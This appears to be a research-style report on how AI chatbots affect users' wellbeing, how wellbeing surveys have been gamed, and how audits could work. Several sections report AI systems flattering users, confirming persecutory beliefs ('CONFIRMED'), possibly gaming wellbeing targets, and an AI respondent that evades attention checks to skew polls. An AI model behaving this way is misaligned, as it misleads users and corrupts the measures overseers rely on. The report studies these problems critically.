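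Having the comparison group give up AI for one day was sensible. If its members had kept their AI throughout, they would have known they were the comparison group, and more of them might have lost interest. But this means the experiment measures the effect of two weeks without AI relative to one day without it, which is probably a little smaller than the full effect.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 with an SD of 10, that would be one point. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The estimate is about as large as the harm to mental health that the Facebook study attributed to the site's arrival at American colleges.

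People who gave up AI for two weeks also reported more in-person contact with others, by 0.18 SD, and more social support, by 0.10 SD. Their working time didn't change detectably. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot, but only 7.7% of the group's written answers mentioned turning to people for something AI would have provided. About 42% described better social interactions, and another 42% described little or no change.

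These participants rarely used ChatGPT for company. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations they shared, and 84% of them said productivity was their most frequent purpose. If the result is right, an AI system could make people lonelier just by answering questions well, because they would have less reason to ask anyone else, and testing the quality of its answers would not reveal this effect.

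Zhao and colleagues found no link between how much time people usually spent with AI each day and how much their loneliness fell. The amount of daily use also made no difference in Anthropic's study. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. But people chose when to open their accounts, so longer-standing users may also differ in other ways.

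### How firm is the loneliness result?

The experiment assigned people at random, so it is stronger evidence of cause than Anthropic's survey, but it was small for the effect it found. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD, three times as large as the one they reported. They gained some precision by using five surveys per person instead of the two they had planned to analyse, and their original method gave an estimate of similar size. But when a small experiment just reaches statistical significance, its estimate is more likely to be too large than too small.

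The researchers had named loneliness and emotional state in advance as separate hypotheses, so they didn't adjust the p-values for testing both. A simple correction for two tests would double the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect may still be real, but an auditor should want a second experiment before ordering a company to change its product.

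Dropout was uneven because the two groups were paid differently. People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, and those in the one-day group $5.71. By the end, 86% of the two-week group still took part but only 74% of the one-day group. If the extra people who left the one-day group had become much less lonely, perhaps because they were out with friends, their absence would make the group look lonelier than it was. For this to produce the whole effect of 0.10 SD, loneliness would have had to fall by roughly 0.7 SD more among the extra leavers than among those who stayed. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the entire result, though it could explain part of it.

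Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, which the researchers could not have hidden. Someone paid to stay off AI may make a point of calling friends, or may expect to feel less lonely and answer accordingly. Phone records or a diary kept by another member of the household would have helped to check the reports of extra contact. Everyone in the study was willing to go without AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably excluded the people who depend on it most.

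Two weeks after people could use AI again, 442 participants answered another survey. The difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 SD. People who had given up AI for two weeks now also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each, which they had not reported when the two weeks ended. They said they were still using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

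The rise in competence is loosely consistent with the fall in capability that Anthropic observed among people who kept using Claude, but it is too early to treat the two findings as confirming each other. The rise in the experiment appeared only at follow-up, after more people had dropped out. In Anthropic's study, capability also rose slightly among people whose use of Claude had increased.

### Trials that changed the chatbot

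Another kind of experiment gives everyone AI but varies its design. The MIT Media Lab randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different ways of using ChatGPT over four weeks, as part of a collaboration announced in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers varied features such as the chatbot's personality and whether people typed or spoke to it. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

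Participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. But they chose how long to spend, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, so the study can show whether the two have different effects, which is useful to a company choosing between designs, but not whether people would have been better off with no chatbot at all.

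In work from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, Kirk and colleagues also studied human-AI relationships. A study by Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees with its users, made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Both studies followed people for about as long as the deactivation experiment did, and Zhao and colleagues report that neither found much change in general psychological wellbeing.

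There is little evidence on whether the effects of such experiments last. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) traced 114 of 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment a year earlier. The groups no longer differed significantly in loneliness, social connectedness or dependence on AI. Even if there had been only two groups of 57 people, an effect would have had to be about 0.52 SD (2.8 × √(2/57)) for the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is five times as large as the effect that giving up AI had on loneliness.

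The share of participants reporting a mental health condition rose from 47% when they joined in 2024 to 67.5% a year later. Without a comparison group of similar people outside the experiment, nobody can say how much of that rise had to do with AI.

### What losing a job does

None of these experiments covers job loss, the harm that many workers fear most. The evidence on it is indirect, because it comes from people who lost work for reasons other than AI. In their review for Google DeepMind, Chan and colleagues conclude that involuntary unemployment damages life satisfaction, mental health and physical health, and raises mortality. The harm goes beyond lost income and grows the longer a person is out of work. Some of it can last after they find another job.

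The comparison in the Facebook study implies that job loss worsens mental health by roughly 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. This is three or four times the effect of two weeks without AI on loneliness, although the two estimates are for different outcomes.

Work itself does not seem to be the whole explanation. Retired people usually report high wellbeing if they chose to stop working, and unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. At that age, others no longer expect them to work. But most lottery winners keep working even after large wins, so people evidently value something in a job besides the pay.

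We can't tell from these findings how closely job loss through AI would resemble a factory closure. If AI displaced a large share of workers at once, being out of work might carry less shame, but finding another job would be harder. Chan and colleagues think people will still be expected to work in the short run, particularly if job losses are concentrated in some occupations. That seems plausible, since an unemployed translator whose neighbours all still have jobs is in much the same social position as any other unemployed person. If so, money alone would make up for only part of the harm of losing a job.

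Fear of losing work to AI could lower wellbeing even before anyone loses a job. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), researchers used Claude to analyse written answers from Claude users. About a fifth of respondents raised concerns about economic displacement. People in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI were three times as likely as those in the least exposed quarter to see their own role as threatened. The share who felt threatened was 1.3 percentage points higher for every 10-point increase in the share of an occupation's tasks that people used Claude for.

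These figures show who worries, but they don't measure who loses work or how unhappy the worry makes people. The researchers inferred occupations and fears from answers to open questions, so someone who was anxious but didn't mention it counted as unworried. The respondents also chose to take part. An official survey that asked each respondent about job insecurity, AI use and life satisfaction could measure the effect of worry much better.

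### Is life satisfaction too broad or too slow?

Studies of people who use AI have found changes in loneliness and capability more easily than changes in general wellbeing.

| Study | Comparison | What changed | No detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giuntella and colleagues | German workers in more and less exposed occupations | Slightly better physical health | Life satisfaction, job satisfaction, mental health |
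| Anthropic | The same 624 Claude users in March and September | Capability, down 0.09 on a five-point scale | Life satisfaction, self-knowledge, relationships |
| Zhao and colleagues, during the abstinence | Fourteen days without AI compared with one | Loneliness, down 0.10 SD; contact in person, up 0.18 SD | Emotional state, general wellbeing |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks later | The same groups | Loneliness, down 0.16 SD; competence and autonomy, up 0.18 SD | Emotional state, general wellbeing |

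The results in the last column don't rule out an effect of AI on general wellbeing. In the follow-up to the deactivation experiment, people who had gone two weeks without AI scored 0.065 SD higher on general wellbeing, with a p-value of 0.32. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.19 SD, so it includes an improvement larger than the estimated fall in loneliness. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that loneliness fell, but only weak evidence about whether general wellbeing changed.

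The breadth of life satisfaction probably explains much of the pattern. It also depends on health, money, work and family, so a change in one part of life affects it less than it affects answers to a question about that part. For example, if loneliness and life satisfaction correlate at −0.5, and AI affects satisfaction only by making people lonelier, a 0.10 SD increase in loneliness would lower satisfaction by about 0.05 SD. That is 0.09 points if the SD is 1.8. An experiment would need around 6,300 people in each group to detect this reliably. Measuring everyone's satisfaction at the start might reduce that to 4,700, but Zhao and colleagues had just over 300.

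At the Treasury's valuation, a loss of 0.09 points in life satisfaction lasting a year would be equivalent to about £1,200 per person. If half of British adults suffered this loss, the national average would fall by 0.045 points, less than the 0.062-point change that the quarterly survey can usually detect. Life satisfaction is therefore a poor way to discover such a harm, but it is the right measure for judging how much the harm matters, because it allows a comparison with other gains and losses.

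There is less evidence that life satisfaction responds too slowly. It fell during the pandemic and falls when people lose their jobs, so it can respond to a large shock within months. Two weeks may be too short for a smaller change to affect how people judge their life as a whole. The delayed rise in competence suggests that some effects take time to appear, but none of the deactivation experiment's surveys came more than a month after the abstinence began. Anthropic's six-month study was long enough for a gradual change to develop, but its users' life satisfaction barely changed. Because the study had no comparison group, Claude may have had no effect, or it may have offset a change from some other cause.

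Life satisfaction is more sensitive to job loss than daily feelings are, partly because many people didn't enjoy the working day. But a company that asked chatbot users only about their life satisfaction could miss that they had stopped calling their friends.

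## How have wellbeing and satisfaction measures been gamed?

Gaming a measure means improving the figure without improving what it represents. This differs from the honest errors in any survey, such as the effect of question order. A company might ask its users only about life satisfaction because it hasn't thought about loneliness, which would be an honest error, or because it expects the answers to look better, which would be gaming.

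### Why a happiness target invites trouble

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target, even if nobody lies. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Governments had hoped to control the economy by controlling the quantity of money, because the two had long moved together. Banks and borrowers then changed their behaviour, and the relationship broke down.

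The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more an indicator matters in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. This is known as Campbell's law, and it applies to people whose work is judged by a figure. In the classic example, a school's funding depends on test scores, so teachers may drill pupils in exam questions, and scores go up while pupils learn less of everything else.

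The Swiss economist Bruno Frey, who has studied happiness for years, thinks governments should not try to maximise it. Frey and Stutzer (2011) complain that happiness researchers tend to give advice as if to a "benevolent dictator" who will use it for everyone's good, though actual politicians also want to win elections. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that once a government makes a national happiness index its main objective, nobody can trust the index to show how happy people are.

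Citizens could game the measures by answering strategically. *Political Economy of Happiness* accepts that people's answers are trustworthy as long as happiness is not an official goal. If politicians' jobs depend on the average, a supporter of the government might answer 10 and an opponent 0. In a survey of 20,000 people, changing one answer from 0 to 10 moves the average by only 0.0005 points. But respondents lose nothing by lying, and it doesn't take many of them to produce a visible change. If 165 of the 20,000 say 0 in protest instead of an honest 7 or 8, the average falls by about 0.06 points, roughly the smallest change that Britain's quarterly survey can usually detect.

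*Happiness and Public Policies* treats government manipulation as the more important problem. That seems right, because a ministry can affect the whole result at once by changing the question or the sample.

Supporters of wellbeing as a policy goal can reply that governments can manipulate any statistic that matters. From 2007, Argentina's government published inflation figures far below independent estimates, which was a reason to make statisticians independent rather than to ignore inflation. Supporters can add that no government pursues a happiness index as its only goal. Britain's Treasury, for example, values a proposal's predicted effects on life satisfaction at a fixed price per point, so a respondent has little to gain from a false answer in this quarter's survey.

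The reply is stronger on government manipulation than on strategic answers. An independent office can stop a minister from altering the results, but it can't stop a citizen from strategically answering 0, and there is no record to check the answer against. Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Happiness and public policy* (2020) shares Frey's worries about incentives but recommends using wellbeing research to diagnose problems and compare institutions, as an input to democratic decisions, which few supporters of wellbeing policy would oppose.

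### Students and villagers who got the answers in advance

Frey's predictions are easiest to check where a survey already has consequences. Britain's National Student Survey asks final-year undergraduates to rate their courses, and newspapers use the results in university league tables. Course satisfaction is only loosely related to wellbeing, but a university has more to lose from a bad score than most governments have from a fall in life satisfaction.

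In 2008 someone at Kingston University tape-recorded a senior lecturer in psychology telling students to inflate their National Student Survey ratings. *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options* (Newman, 2008) quotes the advice to turn a four out of five into a five "because that's what everybody else is doing". The lecturer said employers would think badly of the students' degrees if Kingston came bottom. In Kingston University's *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint* (2008), the vice-chancellor regretted the remarks but called them an isolated incident, and suggested that the lecturer may not have meant them entirely literally.

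This is unusually good evidence of coaching because there is a recording and an official expression of regret. Newman also mentions two less clear cases. London Metropolitan University's business school reportedly told staff to show students a slide saying that their answers would affect the university's reputation and their own award. The head of Anglia Ruskin University wrote to all staff that students needed to understand how their ratings affected the perceived value of their degrees. Both messages gave students a reason to overstate their satisfaction, though neither told anyone to lie.

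Whether such advice works depends on how a league table uses the answers. If a quarter of students raise a 4 to a 5, the average rises by 0.25 points, but the share of students who answer 4 or 5 stays the same. To inflate that share, a lecturer would have to persuade students whose honest answer is 3 to give a 4 or 5.

Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability* (2016) reports that the funding council for English universities had looked into 30 allegations of improper influence on the National Student Survey over seven years. In six cases, staff were suspected of filling in answers themselves. Of the 27 completed investigations, 17 ended with instructions to the university and six produced too little evidence. In the other four, the council judged a course's data unreliable and suppressed the results. The council called this a very small number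 among hundreds of thousands of students. But it normally asked the accused university to investigate itself first, and it refused to name any university, so outsiders couldn't judge how thorough the investigations were.

Most of the allegations dated from 2014 or later, perhaps because people had become more willing to complain. The stakes were also rising. By May 2016 the government had confirmed that it would use the survey in an assessment that could affect the fees a university was allowed to charge. The National Union of Students, which opposed the assessment, voted to sabotage or boycott the survey. Once a policy they disliked depended on their answers, students planned to use those answers against it, which is very close to what Frey and Gallus expect of citizens.

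The closest thing to a documented case involving wellbeing itself comes from the eastern Chinese province of Jiangsu in about 2008. The province was running telephone surveys to find out whether people had become "well-off", an official development goal. According to the blogger Guo Yukuan, retelling a story from a Nanjing newspaper, villagers in the town of Shiqiao received a booklet with sample answers to 16 questions. One asked them to rate their happiness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was between 90 and 100. Village officials promised 2,000 yuan to anyone who got a call and answered correctly, a quarter of the yearly income the booklet told people to claim.

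If one villager in five answered 95 when their honest answer was 70, the average would rise by 5 points out of 100, or 0.5 points on the usual 0 to 10 scale.

China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate “Well-off Society” Survey Results* translates a similar answer sheet from Gaochun, a nearby county. The sheet lists acceptable answers about housing, roads, safety and air quality, all some form of "satisfied". It ends with an instruction to answer other questions, such as age, truthfully. The translation is accompanied by a photograph of the sheet, so it is more direct evidence than Guo's secondhand account. Global Voices (2008) also carried a notice about officials manipulating a happiness survey in one town, but it relied on a translated local report, probably the same story, so it is not independent evidence.

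### Who gets asked, about what, and when

Shiqiao's officials may also have kept some residents from answering. On the day of the survey, many home telephones stopped working. Guo reports that more than 100 people went to complain, and that most of those affected were poor or had argued with officials. The telephones started working again in the afternoon, just after the survey ended.

Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because surveyors can choose numbers at random and still reach only people with working phones. Suppose a tenth of the town would have rated their happiness at 40 and everyone else at 75. The true average is 71.5. If the unhappy tenth have their phones cut off, truthful answers from everyone else will give a survey average of 75.

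A blogger quoted by China Digital Times says that schools in one county closed on the day of a telephone survey, and that pupils had to answer the phone before their parents could and give prepared answers. This rests on one pseudonymous account, so it may be exaggerated.

Officials can also limit the answers people can give. Oneindia (2010) reports that the government of Yongji, a county in northeast China, ran an online poll with only two options, "satisfied" and "very satisfied". It also reports that some government departments competing for public approval organised their staff to vote "dissatisfied" on all the others. Both polls measured opinions of local government, not wellbeing.

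The choice of threshold is subtler, because even a reasonable threshold can make results look better. Bhutan's designers chose their cutoff before they could have known it would give the largest rise, but an official who already had the data could deliberately choose one that did.

Choosing when to run a survey would be among the easiest ways to game it and the hardest to prove. An office free to set its dates could survey during the usual seasonal rise in life satisfaction and report the rise as progress. There is no well-known case of an official doing this with a wellbeing survey, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because officials can nearly always give an innocent explanation for an odd date.

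### Altered rankings and a deleted headline

The most thoroughly investigated case of altered data comes from outside wellbeing statistics, in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. The report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their positions. After staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, the Bank corrected the rankings, moving China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition.

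The law firm WilmerHale then investigated. According to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, it found that the office of Jim Kim, the Bank's president at the time, had pressed for changes to the report's methodology that would raise China's score, "presumably at the direction" of Kim. The investigators also criticised Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, who said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The case involved both changes to data and pressure over the method, and the pressure came from people senior to the statisticians.

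The World Bank (2021) responded by ending the report, saying that trust in its research was vital. Although this was a reaction to gaming rather than an example of it, a government that disliked its own wellbeing figures could give the same reason for dropping them. Outsiders would need to know whether anyone had found real errors. New Zealand's repeal of its wellbeing report is not such a case, because Parliament voted on it in public and officials had published their reasons.

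In 2011 China's censors ordered websites to remove a story headlined "In China 94 per cent Are Unhappy" and told forums not to discuss it, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The figure was a poor one. Dawn attributes it to the polling company Gallup, but ScandAsia's *Only 6% Happy, Survey Finds* more plausibly traces it to a Chinese web portal that had polled about 1,350 of its users, and credits Gallup only with a separate ranking in which China came 125th. The headline also seems to have counted everyone who didn't call themselves happy as unhappy. So the censors suppressed news of an informal poll, not an official statistic, and officials could have corrected the figure by publishing a better survey.

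None of these cases proves that a national government has falsified its wellbeing statistics. Such manipulation may be rare, since few governments have staked much on the results. It may also go unnoticed. The Shiqiao story might never have reached a newspaper if fewer telephones had failed. Most of the cheating came from people who expected to be judged by the results, such as lecturers and village officials. Frey and Gallus worry mainly about national governments, but an auditor would do well to watch people at lower levels.

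The obvious defences would have helped in some of these cases and failed in others.

| Method | Defence | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching respondents | Keep the sample and the date secret | Shiqiao's officials gave the booklet to all the villagers |
| Choosing who is asked | Publish response rates for each area and group | A low rate shows that people are missing, but not why |
| Choosing questions or thresholds | Fix them in advance and release the data, so that others can try alternatives | A choice made in advance can still be biased |
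| Timing the survey | Publish a calendar years ahead | People who know the date can prepare for it |
| Altering data | Have an outside body keep the original answers and recalculate the results | Recalculation can't reveal answers that were false from the start |
| Withholding results | Make publication a legal duty | A legislature can repeal the duty |

Keeping the survey date secret conflicts with publishing a calendar. Interviewing people throughout the year, as Britain's ONS does, mostly solves this because there is no single survey day to prepare for.

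### What an AI company could choose

An AI company that surveys its own users already controls most of what the village officials had to tamper with, so its results can mislead even if everyone answers honestly. It can survey only paying subscribers, which leaves out people who tried the product and gave up. It can ask whether the assistant was helpful today and leave out questions about loneliness. It can also survey people in their first week, while the product is still a novelty.

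The choices are more powerful in combination. Suppose a company's product has no effect on anyone, and the company has data on five questions for four groups of users over three periods, which allows 60 comparisons. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the company should expect one or two good results to publish.

A company can also keep checking its results and stop when it likes them. If it tests at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals, the chance of a false positive rises to about 19%. Half of those false positives would be apparent harms, but the company could keep collecting data until it found an apparent benefit to publicize.

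The usual defence is to publish a plan that names the users, questions and dates before collecting any data. This would expose most of these tricks, but a company could still run a private pilot and then register only the comparison it already knew would look good, or register several plans and publicise only one. An auditor who ran the survey could avoid both problems, but would still rely on the company for a complete list of users, including those who had left.

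### When a system learns from approval

An AI system can game a satisfaction measure without anyone at the company intending it, because of how companies train chatbots. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to give every answer a score *r* that predicts those choices, often by this formula:

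probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose a woman describes an argument with her boyfriend and asks whether he is manipulating her. Answer A says he is and that she deserves better. Answer B asks how he would describe the argument. If 73% of raters prefer A, it scores about one point higher than B regardless of what happens to the relationship, and training makes answers like A more common.

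Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this works well when people can judge an answer immediately, for example by running a piece of code. It works badly for advice about relationships or hard decisions, where the answer people want to hear is often not the one that would help them. They cite research in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off. In other research, models endorsed questionable accounts of a situation much more often than people did. The problem also occurs outside experiments, and OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its chatbot too flattering.

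Commercial incentives have the same effect. If a company tracks retention and time spent, a conversation that solves someone's problem and prompts them to call a friend looks worse than one that keeps them talking. High user ratings are therefore useful evidence that people liked the product, but an auditor should not accept them as evidence about users' wellbeing.

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies let users choose at least one mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Its training would draw on later outcomes, such as whether people regretted a decision or made progress towards their goals. These signals are slow and sparse. If someone feels better after three months and 200 conversations, it is very hard to tell which answers helped. If training also uses a more plentiful signal, that signal will tend to have more influence on the model.

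Goodhart's law also applies to the new target. Suppose a company trained its chatbot to raise the life satisfaction that users report three months later. The chatbot might learn to help people, or it might instead learn to raise the score by lowering their expectations or by mentioning shortly before each survey how well things were going. An auditor could partly guard against this by measuring outcomes that the company had never trained on and keeping them secret. But the auditor would eventually have to publish the results, and the company could then train on those outcomes too.

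### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Anthropic has some direct evidence of the gap between approval and benefit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for what it calls disempowerment, in which an AI system leaves people with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

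The researchers couldn't follow people after a conversation ended, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. A Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of disempowerment, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. For example, if a user with vague symptoms feared a rare disease, the potential for false belief was "severe" if Claude confirmed the fear without caveats, and "none" if Claude said many illnesses cause those symptoms and suggested seeing a doctor.

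Anthropic reports severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed some disempowerment potential, a far higher share than for conversations about software.

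In the worst cases, Claude used replies such as "CONFIRMED" to encourage people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Other users asked what to write to a partner and sent Claude's words unchanged. Some came back and said they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Users had generally asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to the replies.

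Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds, and the pattern was similar across subjects. If Anthropic had measured benefit by thumbs up, these conversations would have counted as better than usual.

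Ratings fell below the average when people seemed to have acted on what Claude told them, in conversations with signs that distorted value judgements or actions had actually occurred. This is partly a product of the method, because one of the signs was that the user expressed regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to give a thumbs up. More worryingly, people who had come to hold false beliefs still rated their conversations above the average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Asking people later, once they have seen the consequences, is a sensible defence against misleading approval, but it would fail for the users whom Claude had misled most successfully.

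The finding has limits. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and tend to do so when it was notably good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone in distress may also have been grateful for the company rather than the bad advice. The study didn't measure wellbeing or later outcomes, so it can't show that these users ended up worse off than they would have been without Claude.

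Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to provoke such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and looked at which ones the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers among the top-scoring ones changed little as the number of answers to choose from increased. This result is better than thumbs-up ratings alone would suggest, probably because Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. But training with a preference model that neither rewards nor penalises disempowering answers won't remove them. The requests were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test is weak evidence of how often such answers occur in ordinary use.

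Disempowerment potential became more common in user-rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, and Anthropic could not explain why. Claude may have changed, people may have grown more willing to confide in it, or complaints about simple mistakes may have become rarer, leaving these conversations as a larger share of the sample. If a regulator made this rate a target, the company might game it, particularly as one of its own models does the grading. The researchers published the grading instructions, so outsiders can apply them to other chatbots, but they can't check the results for Claude without access to the conversations.

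### Survey answers that no person gave

In all the gaming described so far, genuine respondents answered the questions, except in the few cases where university staff may have filled in a survey themselves. AI makes it cheap to fake respondents. Sean Westwood's 2025 paper *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes an AI respondent that plays a consistent character, with an age, an education and a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people, and its written answers matched its character's education.

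Westwood could also instruct it to push a poll towards a chosen result. Even without that instruction, it could work out what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that fitted. This is worse for an audit than careless answering because it can create an effect that doesn't exist, whereas careless answering mostly hides real ones.

A small number of fake answers would be enough to shift a survey's average. Suppose an online survey of 2,000 chatbot users finds an average life satisfaction of 7. Adding 143 false answers of 10 would raise the average to 7.2, the same gain that the employment office hoped to show for its adviser. Westwood's respondent cost about five cents an answer to run, so at that rate the false answers would cost about $7. A competitor could lower the average by the same amount with only 59 answers of 0.

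People can game wellbeing surveys without intending any harm. Many online surveys pay a small fee, and someone who wants the fee without the effort can paste the questions into a chatbot. The answers might describe a typical life instead of that person's own, which would hide the unusual misery an auditor was looking for. Heavy AI users are probably the most likely to do this, so the error would be largest in the group that matters most to an audit of AI's effects.

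Better trick questions are a weak defence, because Westwood's respondent passed nearly all of them and models have improved a great deal since. Controlling who can enter the survey is more effective. National statistical offices choose addresses at random and contact the people who live there, so a stranger can't add a thousand invented respondents. A company could similarly invite only accounts with a long record of ordinary use. Neither method stops a real person from having a chatbot answer the questionnaire. Interviewing people at home can prevent that too, but it costs far more than surveying them online, and detecting the small effects AI seems to have on life satisfaction could take more than 6,000 people in each group.

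## What would a credible wellbeing audit of an AI system need?

A voluntary engineering standard and European law already contain parts of a wellbeing audit, but neither requires anyone to find out whether an AI system has made its users' lives better or worse.

### A standard for the people who build AI

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes IEEE 7010-2020, a standard for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human wellbeing. It is a recommended practice (IEEE, 2020), so a company can ignore it without penalty. It uses indicators from established wellbeing research, much as national programmes do, and covers areas such as life satisfaction, feelings, health, work, education, community and the environment. The paper *IEEE 7010* (Schiff et al., 2020) presents it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical effects of AI.

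Havrda and Rakova (2020) summarise the assessment in four steps in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*. They imagine a company building an AI assistant for parents that suggests games, stories and online content for their children.

1. The company works out whom the assistant might affect, and asks them. Parents and nurseries might warn that it could reduce the time families spend together.
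2. It chooses indicators for a dashboard, which might include the hours that parents and children spend together each week.
3. It plans how to collect the data, and collects them.
4. It analyses the results, improves the assistant and repeats the process.

There seems to be no published case of a company changing a product because of IEEE 7010. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* does describe an Austrian IT consultancy's use of IEEE 7000, a related standard on ethical design. Companies may have used IEEE 7010 privately, but then outsiders can't learn whether it helped.

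A dashboard also can't show whether the assistant caused any change in family time. Havrda and Rakova would therefore add randomised trials and difference-in-differences analysis. They would also have developers share a testing system with governments and civil rights groups. These additions would bring the assessment much closer to an audit, although a company would still have to volunteer for it.

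Newer proposals concentrate on what to measure. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes a "Return on Flourishing", which compares people's lives with how they would have gone without an AI system, then weighs the difference against the system's costs, its risks and the alternatives given up. The method covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. A company could not offset an unacceptable loss in users' relationships with a large gain in their income, which removes one of the main dangers of a composite index. But nobody has tested the method in the field or derived its weights from data, and Ruan and colleagues warn that it isn't ready for use as an automatic reward for training AI.

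Anderson and colleagues want chatbots to offer a mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, and they would judge it over a series of conversations. A warm reply to someone who has slept badly is probably harmless, but the fortieth in a week may not be if the person has stopped sleeping and stopped seeing friends. A test of single replies would score both the same. They also want users to choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. An auditor could randomly assign each consenting user a chatbot in one of these roles, then compare the groups' wellbeing months later.

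### What European law requires of ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, their owners must assess the risks their services create. They must also do this before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", according to the act's text as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Owners must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal.

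On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so the wellbeing duties did not yet apply at the start of December. ChatGPT seems to be the only stand-alone chatbot among the 28 services designated by then. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that AI features inside other designated services can also fall under the act. Examples are the AI Overviews in Google's search results and the chatbot Grok on X. A companion app with a few million users has none of these duties, even if those users are strongly attached to it.

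Even for ChatGPT, the scope of the duties is unclear. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can investigate related systems where applicable. If the Commission reads the term narrowly, OpenAI would have to consider the wellbeing of people who search the web with ChatGPT, but perhaps not of people who confide in it every night without using search.

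The act also sets no threshold for serious harm. Pałka and Ilczuk (2026), in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*, find that it protects three separate things: individuals' mental wellbeing, mental health as part of public health, and the fundamental right to mental integrity. National regulators and the Commission publish a joint yearly review of the risks. In the latest review, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) lists compulsive use and its effects on relationships, and reports concerns about chatbots and the mental wellbeing of minors. The Board does not yet call any company's countermeasures good practice, and it warns that a company's mention of a screen-time tool is no evidence that the tool works.

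### What the EU's auditors check

Each designated service must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, lets auditors demand all the data they need, including personal data, as well as access to staff and testing environments. Their tests may include experiments.

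These audits, however, check whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its users are better off, and their criteria are based on the company's own benchmarks. Suppose OpenAI set a benchmark of showing break reminders to 95% of people who chat for over an hour. An auditor could confirm that it had met the benchmark without anyone knowing whether the reminders helped. Even if the auditor thought the benchmark was poor, the verdict would still be "positive with comments".

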